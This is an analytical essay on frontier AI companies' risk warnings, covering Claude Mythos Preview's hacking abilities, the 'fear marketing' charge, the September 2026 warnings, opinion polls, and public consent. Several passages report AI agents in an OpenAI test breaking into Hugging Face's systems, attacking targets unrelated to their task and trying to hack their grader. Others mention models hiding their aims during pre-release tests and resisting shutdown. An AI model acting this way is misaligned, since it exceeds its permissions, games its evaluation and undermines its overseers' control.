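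Spending in proportion to the risk is harder to define. Jones values an American life at around $10 million. At that value, removing one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth $820 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year, so no company could match its spending to the danger. The share of computing power that goes to safety research is a more practical measure. Gan's scenario assumes 5 percent for a laboratory at full speed, while the AI Futures Project suggests a minimum of 25 percent as an example. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying the risks, addressing them and informing the public, which could mean 5 percent or 25 percent.

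Amodei has done more on binding rules. In June 2026 he conceded that the transparency laws and export controls he had supported until then "are not enough". But the draft bill his company later showed lawmakers was weaker than what his essays called for.

### What would make Anthropic stop

Amodei names one condition for stopping. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition is very hard to meet, because it depends on whether safe AI is possible, not on how dangerous AI is. He could come to think that the chance of catastrophe was 60 percent and still believe that sufficiently careful people could build AI safely, in which case his promise would not require him to stop.

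It is also hard to imagine what evidence would convince Amodei that AI can't be made safe. When one safety method fails, researchers can always hope that the next will work, so a series of failures doesn't prove the task impossible. Anthropic's *Core Views* acknowledged in 2023 that a world in which nobody can make AI safe might look like one in which doing so is easy, until very powerful systems exist. By then, stopping might be too late to help.

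A condition about speed would be more demanding, since a company can build AI too fast even if safe AI is possible. Amodei himself calls building it too fast "reckless". The closest he comes to such a condition is Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the next one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He writes that the driver ought to stop, but Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. If six more generations of models led to dangerous capabilities, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84 days. The comparison is a little unfair if researchers can learn to see further while the car is moving slowly, as Amodei expects. But 84 days is far less than the year or two that Amodei says could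 greatly reduce the risk.

A better trigger would be an event that outsiders could recognize. Probabilities work poorly as triggers because, as Hinton said, they are guesses, and a company under pressure can always guess a little lower. Events have already had some effect. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training during investigations, partly in response to a letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories. Anthropic could promise, for example, to stop training stronger models if one of its models turned out to have hidden its aims during the tests that cleared it for release, and to resume only when outsiders agreed that they understood why it had done so. Before the next training run, it could also ask its embedded evaluators to publish a list of findings that would persuade them it should stop.

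## Claude Mythos and the charge of marketing by fear

Two years before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei helped OpenAI withhold an AI model as too dangerous. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, but declined to release the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. Seven people wrote it, and three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

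Critics accused OpenAI of hype. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made much the same accusation against Anthropic.

### The model OpenAI held back in 2019

OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2, with less than a tenth as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as the full version, so outsiders could not examine the model that worried OpenAI. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the AI magazine The Gradient, called this the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source". The magazine also ran a defense, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate. A third essay, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), made a case for release, though its author did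 not claim to know what OpenAI should have done.

OpenAI wasn't certain about holding GPT-2 back either. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that other groups could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss the policy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large, so the delay could have gained only a few months.

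OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on November 5, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). Terrorism researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Survey respondents rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public.

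So the harm OpenAI feared did not appear in those nine months. That does not prove OpenAI exaggerated, because it had admitted its doubts and returned to the question when it said it would. It had no product to sell in 2019, but it wanted recruits, and the announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview were much more specific. On April 7, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a way to take over a program and had a working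 attack the next morning.

The company had also tested how well Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A month later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability to build complete attacks, rather than the ability to find flaws, had concerned them most.

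Carlini and colleagues expected that such models would eventually help defenders more than attackers. They thought attackers might have the advantage in the meantime if companies released the models carelessly. Anthropic limited access in the hope that the people who maintain important software could repair it before similar models became common.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the program that gave those people access. Its launch partners were Anthropic and eleven other organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The listed price was $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent and $125 per million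 that the model produced.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check most of the claims that day, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing hashes of its reports on some of the flaws. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document with the same code. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's makers about the flaw. Readers could then recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic already had the report in April. Hashes can't show how serious a flaw is, so Anthropic relied on contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

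### Altman's bomb shelter

Later that month Altman said on the Core Memory podcast that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in a few trustworthy hands. He granted that some safety concerns were legitimate. But he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", and only to customers it picks, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

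He was right that Anthropic chose the customers, but his joke treated the $100 million in the announcement as a price they would pay, when it was usage that Anthropic was giving away.

Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction and was already one of OpenAI's leaders when it withheld GPT-2. That history makes his accusation awkward but doesn't make it wrong, and he may know better than most people how such announcements work. He also had a commercial reason to make the charge. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a memo sent to staff shortly before by OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, which said Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction" and the belief that a small elite should be in charge of AI.

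OpenAI did something similar in early May, when it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on hacking, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that its abilities were roughly on par with those of Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). Axios also reported that OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, in August after the model reached what the company considered critical hacking abilities in safety tests (*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

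When a competitor mocks a precaution and then adopts it for its own product, the precaution probably had some merit. OpenAI may have wanted the attention Anthropic was getting. That might explain the limited preview, but it is a weaker explanation for delaying a flagship model that OpenAI could have sold.

### How danger could sell

A warning about a model can help sell it by showing how capable it is, as Serazio argues about talk of extinction. Anthropic came close to making this connection when it attributed Mythos's hacking skill to the model's general ability to understand and modify complex software, which is also what programmers pay for. The claim that a model has broken into every major browser is also easier to understand than a benchmark score, which most buyers can't interpret.

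Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI and predictions of disaster generate press and impress potential investors, and that the environmental harm the companies do is the greater threat. In *AI's Doomsday Hype Highlights the Dark Art of Marketing*, the columnist Parmy Olson makes a similar argument about customers, calling fear "the ultimate sales pitch." She also observes that executives have shifted their warnings from threats to civilization toward threats to jobs and cybersecurity, which, if she is right, makes the warnings easier to check.

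Limited access could also increase demand. A bank that learns JPMorganChase has a tool for finding its own weak points has reason to want one too, and to worry about what attackers will soon have. Official attention also gave the model valuable publicity. Within a week of the announcement, US officials were reportedly urging Wall Street banks to test the model, and British financial regulators were rushing to assess it.

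Finally, Anthropic sells protection against the danger it describes. By June it had released Claude Security, which scans a customer's software for flaws and suggests repairs, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Every security company profits from its customers' fears, and many of its warnings are still correct, but Anthropic is unusual because it also built the thing people were afraid of.

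One Anthropic commercial used fear openly. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes the commercial, which aired during a World Cup quarterfinal in July. It shows a burning house, then a cemetery as a voice asks who will "hit the brakes" if necessary. It ends with the slogan "There's hope in hard questions." Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. The commercial promotes Anthropic's conscientiousness more than its models' power, which fits the narrower suspicion that warnings help companies with a reputation for caution.

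Serazio's own research suggests that AI advertising usually doesn't use fear. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. His claim about doomsday talk concerns news coverage and interviews, and he argues for it without measuring what buyers do.

A researcher could measure this by describing the same model to two groups of business buyers, telling only one group that the developer considers it dangerous, and comparing what each would pay. The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi came closest to this, but they measured how worried people were, not whether they would buy anything. Share prices are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic's shares rose after its November pause, investors could have been pleased by the caution, by the hint of a powerful model, or by something else that day.

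### What outside testers found

Anthropic did not make up Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, which makes the charge of marketing by fear harder to prove. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

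The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. Mythos failed a second simulation at first. By May a newer version had completed both, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

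Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence for each half of Anthropic's claim in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models build attacks from known flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

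The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organizations was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic was also paying for an enormous search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that transfers data over the internet, had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

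Some skeptics pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which seemed about as good, without causing a disaster. Epoch replied that several comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests too easy to separate the two models. The skeptics' argument about the size of the danger is still reasonable, since a fairly similar model was widely used without disaster. But nobody can say how attackers would have used an unrestricted Mythos Preview, and by June Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws that they could begin to repair.

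On this evidence, Anthropic accurately described how well the model could carry out attacks but may have overstated how much better it was at finding flaws. Even an accurate warning can be good advertising, so the tests don't show why Anthropic gave the warning such prominence.

### What holding back cost

The sales that Anthropic gave up would be evidence of its sincerity, but no figure for them seems to be public. The $100 million in free usage was a small sacrifice. In April, Anthropic reported revenue at an annual rate of $30 billion, though OpenAI attributed about $8 billion of that to favorable accounting. By either company's figures, $100 million was less than two days' revenue.

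Limiting access may also have lost Anthropic fewer sales than it seems. Dresser wrote in a memo that Anthropic had failed to buy enough computing capacity. She was a rival, but if she was right, Anthropic could not have served the model to everyone in April anyway.

The restriction on public access was also short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from treating existing safeguards as insufficient to selling a public version in less than three months.

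| 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations |
| May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with hacking and sensitive biology blocked |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners |
| August | OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted defenders |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

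On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. It launched Fable 5 a week later, on June 9. The timing looks bad, but the launch is easier to reconcile with the statement because Fable 5 does not give the public those hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Anthropic sends questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic refused both attackers and defenders, which avoided the hard problem of stopping attackers while still helping defenders.

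OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2 model to everyone, whereas in November 2026 Anthropic still offered Mythos only to vetted users, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The price had fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price, which a company would not do if it were restricting access mainly to charge more.

Anthropic's warnings may also have hurt it in Washington. Soon after the June launch, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend both new models. Two weeks later it let the company offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. While Anthropic was still fighting the order, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on one hacking test. Axios could not find out why the government treated the two companies differently (*White House quiet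 on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026). Anthropic's warnings may have drawn attention to its model, but that is a guess. The government later asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organizations, so a company could face restrictions without advertising danger.

### OpenAI's case against fear

In April 2026 OpenAI's leaders acted as if fear was bad for business. Dresser told staff that "our positive message will win over time". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reported on April 17 that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had called some of the talk about AI "not necessarily responsible". Lehane wanted companies to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. He made these remarks about a week after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Investigators found a manifesto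 that warned of human extinction.

The executives had reason to worry about public opinion. In an NBC News poll, 26 percent of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46 percent a negative one. Warnings of catastrophe can't explain all of the negative opinion, since people also worry about their jobs, their electricity bills and their children. But politicians do use the warnings. When Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill in September to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, he said that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger, according to Fortune (2026).

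Lehane's call for everyone to sound more cheerful was also convenient for OpenAI. It may have been meant to calm a dangerous mood or to protect the company's sales. Platformer, whose columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objected that Altman had himself spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms. Still, OpenAI had a strong incentive to find out which message worked, and it chose optimism. Anthropic was meanwhile catching up with OpenAI among business customers, though that could be because its models were good at programming. At most, this evidence supports the claim that fear may help sell AI to some large customers and investors while making the public more hostile, a trade-off Axios described before the Mythos announcement.

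### Warnings that someone can check

Anthropic's warning about Mythos deserves more trust than its warnings about human extinction because it was easier to test. Testers could give Mythos a network to attack and count the steps it completed. If Anthropic had exaggerated, the British institute's results would have embarrassed it within weeks, so it had good reason to be accurate. Richard Seymour's objection in Jacobin, that language models have no goals of their own, also does not apply to the Mythos warning, because the attackers Anthropic feared were people giving the model instructions.

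Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether a model resists being switched off in an experiment, but they can't observe how often superintelligent AI kills everyone. No test would expose a company that exaggerated that probability by a factor of ten, or one that understated it. Anthropic's accuracy about Mythos is therefore some evidence that it reports its models' abilities honestly, but very little evidence for Amodei's 25 percent estimate.

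Forecasts about the near future are more useful because the public can check them before it is too late to act. On June 2 Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and said those companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse. That 6-to-12-month range began in early December 2026 and ends in June 2027.

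## The warnings of September 2026 and whether the public was notified or consented

In June 2026, while predicting that its rivals would soon match Mythos, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development. It wrote that a slowdown would help societies deal with AI's "immense implications", provided that developers around the world agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Days earlier the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), which put its value at $965 billion. The timing gave more ammunition to critics who had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". But the post's conditions are more revealing than its timing, because Anthropic promised nothing unless its competitors moved too and so gave up very little by making the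 suggestion.

### The resignation of September 8

Three months later, an Anthropic researcher gave the warning much more bluntly. Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On the evening of September 8, he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his charge that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that both were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

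Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and feared what might follow once AI systems helped to build much more capable successors, a qualification that many retellings omitted. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, named commercial pressure as one reason the companies kept building frontier AI.

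Marks also gave some support to Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private than in the press, telling readers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Axios reported. The claim fits some executives better than others. Amodei had already publicly put the chance of a bad outcome at 25 percent, which is higher than Hubinger's estimate but covers a wider range of outcomes. Days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was speeding into a frightening and uncontrollable phase. Amodei then said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Even if Amodei had softened his views in public before, he was now expressing his fear openly.

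Many people took the episode for promotion. Axios found that commentators treated Hubinger's post either as a public relations disaster or as calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. That timing is the main evidence that it was marketing, but the content of the warnings is evidence against it. Coxon accused Anthropic of irresponsibility, and a reputation for responsibility is a large part of what the company sells. Hubinger told potential investors that Anthropic had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build. Anthropic responded by defending its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry, as a company would if the criticism were hurting it. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, also warned that without better alignment people would permanently lose control of superintelligence, and he had no reason to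 advertise Anthropic. Coxon denied that this was a "marketing stunt", but that proves little, since a marketer would say the same. It seems unlikely that anyone planned the episode as an advertisement, although it may still have impressed some investors.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had called even a substantial slowing of AI untenable, but he now wanted one, for two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months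 such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. He said the models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers could learn far more from the models of 2026, so they could use the extra time well. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that Amodei began asking for a slower race when, in Karpf's judgment, Anthropic was winning it.

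His plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's | Each company | Anthropic had committed to this alone and had started |
| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The companies, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult | Altman and Musk had welcomed the plan, and Amodei had outlined a federal law |
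| Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones | Governments | The White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

Altman and Musk endorsed the proposal within two days. Endorsing it required little of them, because the second step could not bind either man until rivals and the government had also acted. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described a call for a global slowdown that was gaining traction.

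Anthropic did carry out the first step. In an October update on its evaluators, it announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Karpf had already quoted a critic's objection that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. The evaluators may well tell the public things it wouldn't otherwise learn, but they can't act for the public if Anthropic ignores them.

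On September 29 the companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter described in November as a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei wrote that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his first one. On December 3 Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those measures could make development safer, but neither limits its speed. Trump had resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

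### What Americans told pollsters

In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, several organizations polled Americans on these dangers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, found that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans and wanted to slow development but not stop it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) and The Express Tribune reported the detailed answers to Politico's survey. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on September 30. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described another poll, by the Associated Press and the research center NORC.

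For comparison, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported survey answers that the magazine collected around the beginning of June, before any of the September warnings.

| Poll | People questioned | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May 29 to June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
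| Politico, September 13 to 15 | 2,064 adults, online | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Quinnipiac, released September 30 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| AP-NORC, released October 8 | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

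These answers measure different things. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about an outcome she thinks very unlikely, so Quinnipiac's 73 percent may include people who do not expect a disaster. The number of choices also affects the results. Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development, because AI was already "good enough", and continuing it for the benefits, and 48 percent chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted to slow down. Many of Politico's 48 percent would probably have chosen slowing down if the poll had offered it. Fewer than half of Americans want a halt, but about three-quarters want companies to slow down or stop.

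### Whether the warnings gave notice

A warning gives notice if it reaches the people at risk in a form they can understand and act on. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for Coxon's posts at more than 100 million people overnight. By September 13 the posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several.

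The warnings also reached fewer people than these totals suggest. In a survey of 1,330 adult U.S. citizens in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 22 percent had heard little or nothing about AI of any kind, though some of them will have heard about it since. The gap is probably larger outside the United States, and Americans are only about 4 percent of the people an extinction would kill. The polls in the table questioned only Americans, so they cannot show how many people in Lagos or Dhaka know that some of AI's builders think it might kill them.

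The warnings made the danger clear, since nobody could misunderstand "kill us all", but they were unclear in other ways. Axios, which urged lawmakers to take the researchers seriously, called their warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Coxon and Hubinger gave a deadline and a rough probability, but the long chain of events in which models improve themselves, escape control and then kill people is very hard to explain in a few posts. Amodei's essay was more useful here because he named an incident, said what worried him about it and forecast a specific kind of damage within a year. Probably few of the people who saw Coxon's posts read it.

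Many Americans seem to have come away worried about a different danger from the one Coxon described. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. That may be sensible, since executives also warn about misuse. But it suggests that general alarm about AI had reached more people than the specific argument about losing control.

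Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report on how people respond to arguments for AI regulation, hints at why. In a first round of tests, the researchers told people to worry about catastrophic risks because others had warned of them, and concluded that this failed to make a plausible case. Yet the same people supported all six policies the researchers offered, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An expert's fear apparently explains little to people who can't see how the disaster would happen, though they may still want companies to report incidents and have a way to switch their systems off.

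Liberals and conservatives also reacted differently to the warning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, to 61 percent in 2026. Among conservatives it barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent. Executives had been warning both groups for three years, so repetition alone can't explain the rise. Distrust of a president who favors rapid development may have contributed, but that is a guess.

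The warnings were weakest on what a hearer could do. Like the asbestos labels, they gave individuals no way to protect themselves. All three of Amodei's steps are for companies and governments. An ordinary citizen can write to a representative, join a campaign or vote. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, had evidently understood the issue and formed a view. She told the Associated Press that the government was letting AI companies "do whatever they want", but the most direct way she could act on that view was to vote in the next election.

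The Argument's poll shows how little of this concern had turned into political pressure by June. While 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. The magazine's headline claim that the rest "don't care" is too harsh. Someone may fear extinction and still put her rent first because it is due sooner, or because no candidate has offered to do anything about AI.

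Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thought the danger would stay theoretical for voters until they saw AI affect their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change that. For most hazards, a crisis would be an ordinary, if painful, way for the public to learn, but with extinction there might be no later election in which voters could act on the lesson. So the September warnings gave Americans and their government real but incomplete notice, and everyone else much less.

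### Whether anyone consented

Consent requires more than notice. A person consents to a risk when he understands it and voluntarily agrees to bear it while he can still refuse.

The public has some of the information it would need to consent. People can consent without knowing how large a danger is, as a volunteer in the first trial of a new drug can when the doctors admit that they do not know what it will do. But the doctors also tell the volunteer what they already know, what they will watch for and which results would end the trial. AI companies publish some of this, such as Anthropic's risk reports, but nobody outside Anthropic can say which findings would make it stop. If Coxon is right that executives soften their words in public, people also do not know how dangerous the builders really think AI is.

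The public's distrust of AI company leaders also makes it hard to say that people have accepted the gamble those leaders are taking for them. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders, while about half of those in Politico's poll thought the leaders believed their own warnings. These findings are compatible, because people can believe a warning is sincere without trusting the person who gives it to manage the risk.

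Voluntary agreement is even harder to find. Nobody forced the public to accept the risk, but its silence doesn't show that it agreed, because nobody asked. Some people have probably stopped objecting because they have heard so often that nobody can stop AI. A company that calls a pause infeasible cannot fairly count these people's resignation to the risk as approval.

The clearest sign of public approval comes from a July survey of Americans by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026). In it, 49.5 percent disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of its benefits, and 35.6 percent agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it. These answers count against the claim that the public simply rejects AI. But "AI" in such a question includes tools that read X-rays and translate menus, and someone can be glad that those exist without accepting a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

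People cannot avoid the risk by refusing to use AI. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 27 percent of Americans said they had never used AI tools. If Hubinger is right, they face the same danger as he does.

### Customers, shareholders and voters

Annenberg found that 22 percent of Americans used AI almost every day and that another 16 percent had used it many times in the past month. They mostly chose to use it, and they have accepted some risk of bad advice or a lost file. A company might cite that acceptance as consent, but, as with assumption of risk in law, it does not cover a catastrophe they could not avoid by giving up the product, since canceling a subscription at most ends their payments for the work.

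Shareholders come closer to real consent because they receive a document that sets out the risks, choose whether to buy, and can sell. But the risk they agree to is losing their money. They also gain if the gamble succeeds, so they poorly represent people who own no shares and would die in the same catastrophe.

Elections are the most serious candidate for a form of public consent. Citizens accept many dangers they would not have chosen, including nuclear weapons, because governments they can vote out made the decision. Trump won the presidency in 2024 and has been open about wanting AI to develop quickly. His defenders can say that he has a mandate and that a president need not follow every poll. They are generally right about polls, because a poll is not a vote and people who tell a pollster they want AI to slow down have not had to think about what they would give up.

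Even so, this election only weakly authorized a risk of extinction. Voters chose a president nearly two years before the September warnings, on many issues at once. By October 2026, 67 percent disapproved of how he was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on it, so someone who wanted a change could not easily tell which party to vote for. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The president's main reason for refusing to slow down is also open to dispute. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argued in November that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

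### A decision for everyone at once

A defender of the companies could object that the demand for consent cannot be met. If everyone had to agree before anyone built advanced AI, one person could block it for more than eight billion others. The same rule would also forbid a pause, since people with diseases that AI might cure have not consented to wait. No society requires everyone's agreement for dams, vaccines or power stations.

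That objection seems right, and it means that individual consent is the wrong standard for a danger that people can only face or avoid together. They can reasonably ask instead for a collective decision by institutions that consult those at risk and have the power to say no. This is close to Hansson's fair system of risk-taking, but it is more about who sets the limits than who receives the benefits.

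The transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union regulate frontier models without banning them, which could be read as permission to continue under conditions. The case is weaker in Washington, because Congress has neither approved the risk nor refused it. The White House accord is not a decision by Congress either, since companies signed it voluntarily and Congress did not vote on its terms. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey, 65 percent of Americans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

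Karpf cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that even without a new law, the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. That would be a public decision of a sort, because the officials making it answer to an elected government.

Executives can answer some of this well by saying that nobody can decide about a danger they have never heard of. The physicists of 1945 could not tell the public about the bomb, so voters had no chance to object before Hiroshima. In September 2026 the warnings had political effects almost at once. The day after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders promised his bill to pause AI development. The British politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. He acknowledged that some people feared the end of humanity while others saw hype before a share sale, and wrote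 that "either way, governments must now step in". A treaty would also give some voice to people outside the United States, whom Congress does not represent.

The answer justifies speaking publicly, and it is the best reason to prefer these executives to ones who say nothing, but it does not justify going ahead before the public has decided. A developer who tells a town that his dam might collapse makes an informed vote possible, but if he keeps building while the council debates, the vote may come too late to matter.

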